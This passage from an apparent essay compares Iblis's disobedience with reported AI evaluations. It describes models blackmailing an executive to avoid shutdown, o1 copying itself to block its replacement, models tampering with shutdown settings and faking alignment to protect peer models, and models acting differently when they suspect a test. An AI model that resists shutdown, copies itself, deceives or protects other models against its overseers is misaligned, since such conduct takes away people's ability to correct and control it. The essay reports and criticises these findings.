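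Iblis pleads that the order was a test rather than a command, and researchers do give AI models fake orders in staged situations. A model might behave differently when it treats a situation as a likely test. But a model that mistakes a real order for a test will have ignored a real order, so the possibility of a test is no better an excuse for the model than for Iblis.

The most important difference from Iblis is that an AI system can go beyond its orders without thinking itself better than anyone. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes a test of 16 models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model had an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's emails, where it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. When they had no other way to achieve their task, several models, including Claude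 Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In another test, OpenAI's o1 had a strongly worded goal and found messages suggesting that a new model would soon replace it. In about 2% of runs, it tried to copy itself and interfere with the replacement.

The researchers designed these situations to produce a conflict, so the results are weak evidence of how often one would arise in normal use. The models in these tests resisted shutdown because it would have stopped them from finishing a task that someone had given them, whereas Iblis objected to the bow itself, which would not have stopped him from finishing anything. Teaching the models humility would therefore do little to prevent this resistance. An engineer would do better to make clear to them that no task is worth completing against the wishes of the people in charge.

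Resistance need not involve pride, even when it doesn't serve an assigned task. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model. Their methods included tampering with shutdown settings and pretending to be aligned. Iblis disobeyed God by refusing to honour another creature, whereas these models protected another model without being asked.
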